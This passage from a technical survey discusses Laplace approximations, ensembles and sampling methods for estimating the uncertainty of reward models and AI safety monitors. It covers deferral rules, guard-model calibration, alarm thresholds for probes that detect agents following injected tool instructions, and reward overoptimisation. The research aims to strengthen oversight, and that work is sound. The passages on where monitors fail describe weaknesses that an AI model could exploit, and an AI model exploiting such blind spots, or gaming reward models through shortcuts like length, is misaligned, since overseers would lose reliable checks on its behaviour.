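The other Bayesian methods gave better probability forecasts than ordinary fine-tuning in this test, but Laplace-LoRA did not. Samplawski and colleagues suspect that so few examples gave a poor estimate of the Hessian. A reward model trained on tens of thousands of comparisons might not have this problem, but one that has just begun to learn about a new kind of response would have few relevant comparisons for estimating the Hessian.

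## Can Laplace uncertainty tell a monitor when to defer?

A monitor can defer by passing a case to a person or a stronger model instead of deciding alone. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) describes a deferral policy by its coverage, the share of cases the model decides alone, and its risk, the error rate on those cases. Deferring more cases lowers the risk only if the model would have been wrong more often on those cases than on the ones it still decides.

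A monitor can defer without a posterior. *BanglaVeilGuard* (2026) describes a logistic classifier that screens prompts in Bangla using probabilities from a single fitted set of weights. It refuses a prompt that has at least a 43% probability of being unsafe. Otherwise, it sends the prompt for review if no label has a probability above 55%, and allows it if one does.

Such a rule depends on the quality of the probabilities, which is often poor. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) measured the expected calibration error of nine language models fine-tuned as monitors. This error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy among predictions of similar confidence. The lowest average error for any model was 14.4% on prompts and 11.4% on responses, and most of the models were overconfident. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek,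 Mălan and colleagues, 2026) reported 13.8% for Qwen3Guard and 8.8% for its own monitor, which compares how well the labels "safe" and "unsafe" each explain the text. The improvement came from a different training objective, without any posterior over the weights.

### Moderated probabilities

MacKay (1992), in *The Evidence Framework Applied to Classification Networks*, argued that a classifier should average its output over the posterior, and called the effect "moderation". Let m be the monitor's logit, the log odds that a prompt is harmful, and let s² be its Laplace variance. The approximation given earlier for reward differences then becomes

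P(harmful) ≈ σ(m/√(1 + πs²/8)).

With a logit of 3 and a variance of 9, the square root is about 2.13, so the probability falls from 0.95 to 0.80. A monitor that defers whenever its confidence is below 90% would defer this case only with moderation. *Bayesian Mixture of Experts For Large Language Models* (2025) prefers averaging over samples from the Gaussian to using the formula, but the exact average here is 0.81, so the choice hardly matters.

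Moderation never moves a probability across 50%, because dividing m by a positive number doesn't change its sign. The exact average doesn't cross 50% either, since the Gaussian is symmetric around m. A monitor that blocks everything above 50% therefore makes the same blocking decisions with or without moderation, and only its deferrals change.

Many monitors use a threshold other than 50%, so moderation can change their verdicts. A two-label monitor with the thresholds from *BanglaVeilGuard* would allow a prompt that it gave a 40% chance of being unsafe. If the logit had a variance of 9, moderation would raise that chance to 45%, and the monitor would refuse the prompt. With a blocking threshold of 90%, the same variance could instead lead the monitor to allow a prompt that it would block without moderation.

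Laplace adds something beyond temperature scaling only when the variance differs between prompts. If every prompt had the same variance, moderation would only rescale the logits, and a team with time to review a fixed number of cases would review the same ones. Suppose one prompt has a logit of 3 and a variance of 9, and another has a logit of 2 and a variance of 0.1. Ordinary confidence is 95% for the first and 88% for the second, so the second is reviewed first. After moderation, confidence is 80% for the first and 88% for the second, so the order is reversed.

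The difference can be large for inputs far from the training data. Ordinary ReLU classifiers can become arbitrarily confident on such inputs. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) shows that a Gaussian over the weights, even just the last layer's, prevents this. For example, in a linear monitor without a constant term, multiplying all the activations by a large number multiplies both m and s by that number, so the moderated logit approaches 1.6 × m/s instead of growing without limit. If m and s both start at 3, confidence never exceeds 83%. But if the training data determine that direction well, say with m = 3 and s = 0.3, the limit is above 99.99%, so a very unusual input can still receive a confident verdict.

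### The single peak of a linear probe

Laplace is better justified for a linear probe than for most networks. The probe takes activations a from a frozen language model and outputs the logit θᵀa. Because the logit is linear in θ, a probe with a Gaussian prior has a single-peaked posterior, as the linear reward model did, so there is no minor mode to miss. The prior is essential when the probe has more weights than training examples, because some setting of the weights then usually separates the two classes perfectly. Without the prior, scaling up those weights would keep lowering the loss, and there would be no peak.

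A posterior with one peak can still be lopsided. Suppose a probe with a single weight has seen ten examples that all favour a positive weight equally, and α = 0.1. The trained weight is 3.36 and the Gaussian's standard deviation is 1.53. For another example of the same kind, the unmoderated probability is 97%. Averaging over the true posterior gives 96%, but averaging over the Gaussian gives only 92%, because the Gaussian extends to small weights that are unlikely given the data. With a deferral threshold of 95%, Laplace would send this case to a reviewer unnecessarily.

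*Tight Bounds on the Laplace Approximation Accuracy in High Dimensions* (Katsevich, 2023) proves that the Laplace approximation's error for logistic regression can be of order d/√n with d weights and n examples, so in general n must be much larger than d². A probe on the 8,192 activations of one layer of Llama-3.3-70B would need far more than 67 million examples. But this requirement is for the whole joint distribution, and the variance of one logit may be accurate with much less data.

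Not all probes have this single peak. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways to combine activations from different words in a conversation. Averaging the activations, or taking only the last one, leaves the logit linear in θ. The best probe on the development data learned both how much attention to give each word and how to score it, so its loss need not be convex. It was only slightly better than averaging, so a developer might lose little accuracy by using averaging, which has a posterior that is easier to approximate.

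A posterior over probes can also separate two reasons for deferring, an ambiguous input and a lack of evidence. *Gaussian Process Probes (GPP) for Uncertainty-Aware Probing* (Wang, Ku and colleagues, 2023) puts a Gaussian prior on linear functions of a model's activations and approximates the labels' distribution to get the posterior in closed form. People disagree about whether an olive is a fruit, and the probe gave it a 57% chance of being one, based on plenty of evidence. The researchers also invented a concept, "blicket", and showed the probe an olive in a martini glass as an example. The probe then gave an olive on a tree a 91% chance of being a blicket, but based on little evidence.

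A rule that defers only when the probability is near 50% would send the first case for review but not the second. Yet a reviewer who knows what "blicket" means could settle the second case, while a reviewer might do no better than chance on the first. Moderation combines the two kinds of uncertainty into one number, so a developer may also want to look at s² separately. Wang and colleagues tested their probes on images, where the probes detected unfamiliar inputs about as well as established methods.

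### Alternatives outside the probe

Fixing the activations leaves only one peak, but a different layer, set of features or collection of examples could still give a different solution. The developer chooses all three before training the probe, and the Gaussian doesn't account for uncertainty in those choices.

McKenzie and colleagues used layer 31 of 80, which they had chosen by cross-validation with an early version of their probe. Suppose that a probe on this layer gave a prompt a logit of 2 with a posterior variance of 0.09, and an equally accurate probe on another layer gave it a logit of −2 with the same variance. If the two probes were equally plausible, the variance of the logit across both would be 4.09, and the probability of harm would be 50%. The probability of harm would be above 85% using only the first probe's posterior and below 15% using only the second's.

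Probes that use very different features can be almost equally accurate. *GateWatch* (2026) compares two kinds of probe on 24 tasks. Both use features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses activations as thousands of features, few of which are active at once. A probe that uses about 16,000 features averaged 81.7% accuracy. Small logical rules that use 3.8 features on average reached 80.5%, and they matched or beat the larger probe on ten tasks. A Gaussian over the larger probe's weights cannot represent these rules, because they combine features through logic gates instead of a weighted sum.

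Training examples can also contain a shortcut. When McKenzie and colleagues first asked GPT-4o to write high-stakes and low-stakes conversations, particular words made the two kinds too easy to tell apart. They changed the procedure and removed examples that a word-counting classifier could sort too easily. If the shortcut remained and the chosen activations represented both the words and the real stakes, Laplace variance could reveal the ambiguity, as it did for correctness and length. If they represented only the words, the probe could be confidently wrong.

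*Can Linear Probes Measure LLM Uncertainty?* (2025) fits Bayesian linear models that predict each layer's activations from those of the previous layer, with separate models for correct and incorrect answers. A further regression combines evidence from the layers, instead of relying on one, to predict whether the language model has answered correctly. The analysis therefore covers more of the choice of features, but still not the choice of training questions.

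When the monitor is a fine-tuned network, training changes the features as well as the output weights, so the posterior covers both. That posterior can have many peaks, and symmetries can distort the Gaussian fitted at each one. Restricting Laplace to the last layer gives a single peak again, but only because it treats the learned features as fixed.

### The closest tests

No one appears to have published a test of Laplace uncertainty on a deployed monitor. The closest evidence comes from classifiers of online comments and reviews.

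Kivlichan, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation*, simulated the whole process of deferral. They trained versions of BERT to recognise toxic comments on Wikipedia and then applied them to comments on news sites. The classifier could send between 0.1% and 20% of comments to simulated moderators, who always gave the right answer. In that case,

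final accuracy = classifier's accuracy + share reviewed × share of reviewed comments it had got wrong.

If the classifier sends 5% of comments for review and would have got 40% of those wrong, review adds two percentage points to accuracy. A good uncertainty estimate helps by raising the 40%, so that more of the reviewed comments are ones the classifier would have got wrong.

Kivlichan and colleagues compared sending reviewers the comments with the highest toxicity scores against sending those with probabilities closest to 50%. The second rule, which selects the most uncertain comments, gave better overall results. On Wikipedia comments, switching to this rule helped more than any change of model, including ensembles, dropout and an approximate Gaussian process. Ordinary BERT can use the same rule without a posterior. On the news comments, the models trained with the standard loss differed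 little in how well their uncertainty identified their errors, scoring from 0.35 to 0.37 on a scale of 0 to 1.

Seligmann, Becker and colleagues (2023) tested last-layer Laplace in *Beyond Deep Ensembles*. They fine-tuned DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, to recognise toxic comments and to predict the star ratings of Amazon reviews. For comments, they reported each method's results on the group where it was least accurate. The groups were defined partly by the identities mentioned in the comments. For reviews, they tested on reviewers who were not in the training data. All figures in the table are percentages, and the last three columns give the expected calibration error.

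| Method | Accuracy, worst comment group | Error, worst comment group | Error, all comments | Error, new reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 42.0 | 35.3 | 1.2 | 6.7 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 42.4 | 34.8 | 1.1 | 6.7 |
| Deep ensemble | 41.9 | 34.9 | 1.0 | 5.8 |
| SWAG | 44.8 | 19.7 | 15.2 | 3.2 |

The Laplace approximation made almost no difference to the text classifiers, and the small improvement on the worst group was well within the variation between runs. The ordinary classifier was right on only 42% of that group's comments, but its average confidence was about 77%, so a rule that deferred only low-confidence cases would miss many of its errors. With so many training examples, the last layer's weights were probably well determined, so the Gaussian over them was narrow even though the features didn't suit these comments.

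SWAG reduced the error on the worst group but made the classifier badly underconfident on comments overall. Ensembles helped little. Seligmann and colleagues suspect that the ensemble members, which all started from the same pretrained model, ended up in the same mode.

Their results on images were more varied, so a developer can't assume that adding Laplace to a working classifier is harmless. Last-layer Laplace cut the calibration error from 14.0% to 5.3% on photographs of wild animals from new camera locations. But on satellite images it reduced accuracy in the worst region from 31% to 21%, and drawing 1,000 samples instead of ten recovered only a few percentage points.

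### Where to put the threshold

Even a good ranking of doubtful cases does not determine how many to defer. McKenzie and colleagues chose the prompts whose scores were closest to the median, because their probes' probabilities were too poorly calibrated to select by distance from 50%. They then averaged the probe's score with a larger model's. The combination did better than either model alone across a range of computing budgets. But their test data contained equal numbers of high- and low-stakes cases, which puts the median near the boundary between them. If only 1% of real traffic were high-stakes, the median prompt would probably be obviously low-stakes, and the rule would select the wrong cases for review.

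A threshold chosen on held-out examples can also fail later. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, tested probes that predict whether an AI agent will follow malicious instructions hidden in the results of its tools. One probe ranked an unsafe attempt above a safe one 92% of the time. At a threshold meant to give 5% false alarms, it detected none of the 38 cases with an unsafe attempt. Thresholds meant to give 10% false alarms gave 19–20% for two other monitors. These figures are imprecise because the test had slightly fewer unsafe cases than Gao had required in advance, but they show that a good ranking does not guarantee that a threshold will work as intended.

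Showing with 95% confidence that a monitor's false-alarm rate is at most 5% takes at least 59 independent harmless cases. If the true rate were 5%, the chance that all 59 stayed below the alarm threshold would be 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%. The cases must also match the unit for which false alarms matter, such as a whole task rather than a single step. If a monitor checks ten steps of a task and has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm at each, it will raise at least one false alarm in about 40% of harmless tasks.

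Moderated probabilities need the same calibration, because a Gaussian with the wrong width shifts them too. The guarantee also assumes that future cases come from the same distribution as the 59. A developer could use Laplace variance to detect when they do not, provided the new cases differ in the activations that the probe takes as input and in directions that its training data left uncertain.

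## Which methods find the solutions that a local Gaussian misses?

The simplest way to look for other solutions is to retrain the network from a different random start. Fort and colleagues found that independently trained image classifiers differed more from one another than networks sampled around a single solution did. How much retraining reveals about a reward model depends on how much of the network each run trains from scratch.

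### New heads on the same network

*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan, 2025) compares ten reward models trained on the same set of about 50,000 comparisons. On four benchmark datasets, the ten scores for a single response had a variance of roughly 3 to 14. The difference in score between two responses also varied substantially across models, so constant offsets between the models do not fully explain the disagreement.

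Banerjee and colleagues' ten models were ten linear heads on one network. They trained the language model Gemma-2B-it with a single head, then froze the network, added nine more heads and trained all ten for half a pass through the data. The loss of a linear head is convex, so the heads cannot lie in separate basins. They probably disagree because the training was too short to move them far from their different starting weights in the flatter directions of a single basin. A last-layer Laplace approximation also covers those directions, without retraining.

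Banerjee and colleagues still used the disagreement among the ten heads in training. They trained 80 copies of GPT-2 with ordinary PPO and another 80 with a penalty for moving away from the original model that was larger where the heads disagreed. A larger reward model scored 29% of the ordinary copies below the original model, compared with 5% of the others, though the two groups' average rewards did not differ significantly. But the new penalty multiplies the ordinary one by the variance of the ten scores, which averaged above 4 on the benchmarks, so it was probably heavier overall, and a uniformly heavier penalty might have worked just as well.

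### Ensembles of reward models

Most of the evidence on full reward-model ensembles dates from 2022 to 2024 and comes from models that are small by today's standards. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, found that choosing new comparisons by ensemble disagreement worked no better than choosing them at random. They suspected that the ensemble members were too similar because all of them started from the same pretrained model.

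In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) got much better results with ensembles of the same kind. They used a gold model with 7 billion parameters to label pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts, and in some experiments they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among annotators. They fine-tuned five proxy reward models on identical data, varying only the starting weights of the output head and the order of the examples. They combined the five scores by taking the mean, the minimum, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance. The last has the same form as the variance penalty that Yang and colleagues later used with a Laplace approximation.

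With proxies of 44 million parameters and best-of-n sampling up to n = 12,500, the ensembles raised the final gold score by about 30% over the average single proxy. With flipped labels, the gain was about 75%. Averaging the ensemble's scores still led to overoptimisation with these labels, but taking the minimum or penalising variance did not. In reinforcement learning, those two methods prevented overoptimisation only when combined with a small penalty for moving away from the original model. A single proxy needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably lowered the final gold score.

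*Helping or Herding?* tested whether sharing a pretrained model limits an ensemble. The researchers pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, changing only the random seed. They fine-tuned each model five times per task, giving 25 reward models per task at each size. On summaries, the accuracy of the 25 largest reward models had a standard deviation of only 0.8 percentage points. Yet two reward models with different pretraining seeds chose a different best response out of 16 more than half the time. When a reward model chose a response, models that shared its pretraining seed also rated that response more favourably than other models did, and this gap did not close as model size increased.

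Ensembles of reward models with different pretraining seeds worked better than ensembles with different fine-tuning seeds, and both beat single models, but neither eliminated overoptimisation. Language models trained for factual summaries wrote summaries that were too short, those trained for summary quality wrote summaries that were too long, and assistants overused formulaic answers. In one example, every reward model in the ensemble gave a high score to a wordy reply that did not answer the request.

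Penalizing disagreement between ensemble members cannot remove an error they all share, because disagreement reflects only their individual errors. Suppose each member's score has a shared error with variance 1 and an independent individual error with variance 1. A single member's total error then has variance 2. Averaging five members reduces the variance to 1.2, but adding more members cannot reduce it below 1.

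The two studies also define error differently. Coste and colleagues treat the gold model's score as the truth, so any bias in the gold model counts as quality. *Helping or Herding?* used human preferences for dialogue and summary quality, and also inspected the outputs for faults the reward models had missed.

Bradley–Terry rewards have a free offset, which can also distort combined scores. If one member scores every response three points below the others, the minimum is nearly always that member's score, and the other four have almost no influence. *Helping or Herding?* prevents this by adding η(r⁺ + r⁻)² to the loss, where η is a small constant and r⁺ and r⁻ are the scores of the chosen and rejected responses. This term pulls the sum of the two scores towards zero.

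Later work has mostly reduced the compute that ensembles need by having their members share more of the network. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) replaced three reward models of 1.3 billion parameters with one that has three linear heads, and reports that this counteracted the fall in gold score under ordinary PPO. *WARM* averages several reward models into one, and Banerjee and colleagues train only the heads. These methods may reduce random error with little extra compute, but members that share more of the network can reveal fewer alternative solutions. A developer who cannot pretrain several models could instead fine-tune open-weight models from different companies, which differ in training data as well as seed.

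### Why every restart can miss the same solution

Training runs reach some solutions only rarely. In experiments by Juneja and colleagues, 12 of 100 BERT models belonged to the smaller group. If 12% of runs reach a solution, there is a 53% chance that five runs will all miss it, and a 95% chance of finding it takes 24 runs.

Gradient descent reaches some other solutions so rarely that more runs barely help. The four-weight reward model from the section on flat directions is an example. Its reward is w₁w₂ × correct + w₃w₄ × long, and in every training pair one response is one unit more correct and two units longer. By the time training in small steps has multiplied the correctness weights by 10, it has multiplied the length weights by 100. The model therefore fits the data through length first, which leaves little error to train the correctness weights.

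If the starting weights are random with a standard deviation of 0.01, only about one run in 250 produces a model that prefers a response one unit more correct to one that is two units longer. An ensemble of five would contain such a model about 2% of the time. With starting weights ten times smaller, only about one run in 2,500 produces one. Yet these models have about 30% of the posterior probability when α = 1, because the data determine only the sum w₁w₂ + 2w₃w₄.

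How often training reaches a solution can differ greatly from how probable the solution is. Gradient descent tends to rely on easy features, a tendency called simplicity bias. A reward model can probably detect length more easily than the correctness of a proof, so all members of an ensemble may learn length and agree with one another.

### One Gaussian per solution

A mixture of Laplace approximations fits a Gaussian around each of K trained solutions:

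p(θ | D) ≈ Σₖ πₖ N(θ; θₖ, Σₖ), with πₖ ∝ e^(−L(θₖ)) √det Σₖ.

Here N(θ; θₖ, Σₖ) is a Gaussian with mean θₖ and covariance Σₖ. The weight πₖ comes from multiplying the peak's height by its volume, as in the earlier estimate of a mode's mass. *Sampling via Gaussian Mixture Approximations* (Huang, 2025) uses this formula for modes found by running an optimiser from many starting points.

The solutions' weights are fragile for large networks, and not only because of errors in the determinant. The formula sums the loss over all comparisons, so with 62,000 of them, a difference of 0.0001 in average loss changes the ratio of two weights by a factor of about 490. Stopping one run slightly early could have that effect. The weights also depend on α. If one solution has no curvature from the data in ten directions where another has a curvature of 100, lowering α from 1 to 0.1 multiplies the first solution's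 relative weight by almost 100,000, all else equal.

Huang starts from these weights and can then adjust them to match the posterior density at sampled points. Multi-path Pathfinder instead reweights individual samples by their density. Neither adjustment can add a mode that every run missed.

Eschenhagen, Daxberger and colleagues (2021), in *Mixtures of Laplace Approximations for Improved Post-Hoc Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, gave every network the same weight. They argued that networks differing only in their random initialization should have equal evidence, and found that their estimates of the evidence varied little. But with equal weights, each kind of solution counts in proportion to the number of runs that reach it. In the four-weight example, the correctness solutions would again get about 0.4% of the mixture on average, although they hold 30% of the posterior.

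Eschenhagen and colleagues trained five image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and fitted a Gaussian over each one's last layer. The table gives each method's AUC, in percent, for distinguishing unfamiliar images from familiar ones.

| Method | House numbers | Classrooms | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 91.7 | 94.3 | 90.0 |
| One network with Laplace | 93.6 | 95.4 | 90.8 |
| Five networks | 95.4 | 96.0 | 91.3 |
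| Five networks with Laplace | 96.2 | 96.9 | 92.0 |

Training five networks helped more than adding Laplace to one, and doing both helped most. On distorted versions of familiar images, however, one network with Laplace was better calibrated than five without it. Eschenhagen and colleagues conclude that covering several modes is not the only reason ensembles do well. Once the networks are trained, adding the Gaussians takes little extra time. Fitting all five Gaussians took 156 seconds, and predicting on the whole test set took 4.0 seconds instead of 3.8.

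Compared with an ordinary ensemble, a similar method by Malmström and colleagues cut the calibration error on CIFAR-10 from 1.19 to 0.63, but it also lowered the AUC for telling clothing from digits from 0.94 to 0.87. One possible reason for the lower AUC is that the method averages the networks' sampled outputs before converting them to probabilities, and an average of jointly Gaussian variables has only one peak. For the two probes in the section on monitors, with logits of 2 and −2, a mixture keeps both peaks, while averaging independent samples from the two gives a single peak at zero with a variance of 0.045, which hides the disagreement.

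Mixtures have also appeared in work on Bayesian optimisation, which uses a model's uncertainty to decide where to evaluate a function next when each evaluation takes substantial time or money. In *Promises and Pitfalls of the Linearized Laplace in Bayesian Optimization*, Kristiadi, Immer and colleagues (2023) used a single Laplace approximation for the optimisation itself and tested mixtures only on four small regression datasets, with 1 to 200 training examples. The mixture predicted better than an ordinary ensemble of the same size when they tuned the prior after training, but one Gaussian did about as well as several when they tuned it during training.

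The same paper gives a reason to be cautious about covariances. Kristiadi and colleagues measured how well each method jointly predicted the labels of several inputs, which depends on the correlations between predictions. On a scale where 0 is perfect and 1 is as bad as guessing, an ensemble scored 0.38 and an ordinary network 0.39. The two versions of single-Gaussian Laplace scored 0.57 and 0.64, although all the methods were about equally accurate. The researchers did not find the cause. A reward model's preference between two responses also depends on such a correlation, so it would be worth checking whether this result holds for reward models.

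### Training models to disagree

A developer can train directly for a different solution instead of relying on random starts to find one. Ridge Rider does this by following different directions from a saddle. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) introduced DivDis, which changes the loss. DivDis trains one network with several output heads, each of which must fit the labelled data, and adds a penalty if one head's predictions on a separate set of unlabelled inputs give information about another's.

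The penalty uses mutual information, which measures how much we can learn about one head's prediction from the other's. Suppose the correct response is the longer one in half the unlabelled pairs and the shorter one in the other half. Two heads that both follow length always agree, so their mutual information is one bit, the maximum for two equally likely answers. If one head follows length and the other follows correctness, they agree half the time and their mutual information is zero. The penalty therefore pushes one head away from length.

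The unlabelled pairs must include some in which the correct response is longer and some in which it is shorter. A length head and a correctness head would always agree if the correct response were always longer, as in the training data, and would always disagree if it were always shorter. In either case, one head's answer would determine the other's, so the pair of heads that the developer wants would get the maximum penalty.

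DivDis then uses a few labels to choose between the heads, ideally on inputs where they disagree. If two heads disagree and each assigns 89% probability to the response it prefers, two labels that agree with one head favour it by about 65 to 1. This takes much less compute than training hundreds of models in the hope that one learns correctness. But a head can also differ because it follows an irrelevant feature, such as punctuation. And because the loss trains the heads to disagree, the share of heads that favour a response is a poor guide to how probable that preference is under the posterior.

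*Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* (Zhai et al., 2023) encourages diversity in the weights instead of the predictions. The method trains several LoRA adapters on one language model and rewards a large nuclear norm (the sum of the singular values) for the adapters' matrices placed side by side. For example, two vectors of length 1 placed side by side have a nuclear norm of 1.41 if they are identical and 2 if they are at right angles.

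This prevents the adapters from becoming copies of one another, but adapters with different weights can still produce the same reward. For example, one might detect length in an early layer and another in a late layer. Malmström and colleagues suggest training that pushes the networks' parameters apart. This has a similar weakness, because two networks trained from scratch could have very different parameters and still be reordered copies of each other. If the aim is to find a different reward function, measuring differences in scores makes more sense.

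### Samplers that move between solutions

Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) explores the posterior with a long sequence of random steps. A common version for neural networks adds noise to gradient descent:

θ_new = θ − ε∇L(θ) + √(2ε) × noise,

where ε is the step size and the noise is standard Gaussian. If the steps are small and the run is long enough, the time spent in each region approaches its posterior probability. In practice, minibatches replace the full gradient and introduce further error.

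A high ridge between two solutions can make it impossible to run a sampler long enough to find both. In the θ² example, the loss at the top of the ridge is 50 higher than at either solution, so the posterior density there is about 5 × 10²¹ times lower. A sampler with small steps would almost never cross the ridge.

*Cyclical Stochastic Gradient MCMC for Bayesian Deep Learning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2020) varies the step size in cycles. Each cycle starts with large steps that can move the network into another basin, then takes smaller steps and collects samples. In the θ² example, gradient steps with ε = 0.01 and no noise take the weight from 1.1 to 0.64, then 1.39, then −1.24, on the other side of the ridge. Smaller steps from there would lead to −1. One long run can collect several solutions this way, and each cycle takes about as much compute as a short training run.

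The large steps do not follow the posterior, so the number of visits to a basin does not measure its probability. In the version of the θ² example where a fine-tuning prior gives the minor mode 27% of the posterior, the training loss is the same on both sides and dominates the large steps, so the cycles would end on each side about equally often. In a large network, each new cycle also starts with the features the last one learned, so it may return to a similar reward model.

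Sampling has a clearer advantage over restarts when a path of low loss joins the solutions. In the four-weight model, no ridge separates the length solution from the correctness solution, so noise can move the weights along the path between them. A long enough run with small steps would spend about 30% of its time on models that prefer the more correct response, whereas only 0.4% of restarts find one. But a developer cannot easily tell whether a run on a large network has been long enough. Running several chains from different starts is a standard check, but they could all reach the length solution first and stay there.

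### Planting a known confound

A developer can compare these methods by building a dataset in which two rewards fit equally well and seeing whether each method finds both.

1. Choose questions with answers that a program can check, such as arithmetic problems. Generate short and long versions of both correct and wrong answers.
2. Train only on comparisons between a long correct answer and a short wrong one, and always label the correct answer as better.
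3. Set aside conflict pairs, in which a short correct answer meets a long wrong one. Do not use them to train, choose α or decide when to stop.
4. Draw many reward models from each method's posterior. For an ensemble, each member is one draw.
5. Measure each drawn model's accuracy on the conflict pairs. The share of models that exceed a threshold such as 90% estimates the probability that the method gives to the intended reward.

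The developer has to measure each model's accuracy separately, because an average forecast of 50% on the conflict pairs could come from a mix of models that reward correctness and models that reward length, or from models that have learned to reward neither.

In the four-weight example, a model prefers the more correct response if its result on the conflict comparison is above zero. Linearised Laplace around the length solution assigns this a probability of less than one in a million, random restarts about 0.4%, and the full posterior about 30%. For a real network, there is no exact posterior to compare with, and the right figure depends on the prior, but a probability of several percent for the intended reward would at least be a warning to the developer.

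Two changes to the training data help to interpret the result. If the developer makes length independent of correctness, the data identify the intended reward, so a good method should give it nearly all the probability. A method that remains uncertain has too wide a posterior. If the developer instead adds a few conflict pairs, say 1% of the training data, the data again favour correctness, so a method that still returns mostly length-based models is failing to find the better solution.

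Small ensembles make the test imprecise. If none of five members learns the intended reward, the true share of runs that would learn it could still be as high as 45%, with 95% confidence. Ruling out a share above 5% at the same confidence would take 59 runs, none of which learns it. DivDis needs unlabelled conflict pairs during training, so a fair comparison would need separate pairs for the final test and a note that DivDis used this extra information.

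The table compares the methods, with K standing for the number of models, adapters or cycles.

| Method | What it can reveal | What it can miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| New linear heads | Flat directions of the last layer | Features that the shared network lacks | One full run and a short run for the heads |
| New fine-tuning seeds | Solutions that some runs reach | Errors inherited from shared pretraining | K fine-tuning runs |
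| New pretraining seeds | Solutions that depend on the pretrained features | Errors that every run learns from the same preference data | K pretraining runs and K fine-tuning runs |
| Mixture of Laplace approximations | The solutions from K runs and the uncertainty around each | Solutions that no run reached, and reliable weights for the rest | K fine-tuning runs and K curvature estimates |
| DivDis | Features that separate on the unlabelled inputs | How probable each solution is | One run with several heads, and a few extra labels |
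| Diverse LoRA ensemble | Solutions with different adapter weights | Other rewards, if different weights give the same scores | K adapters trained together |
| Cyclical MCMC | Solutions within reach of large steps | Distant solutions, and the probability of each basin | One long run, or about K short ones |
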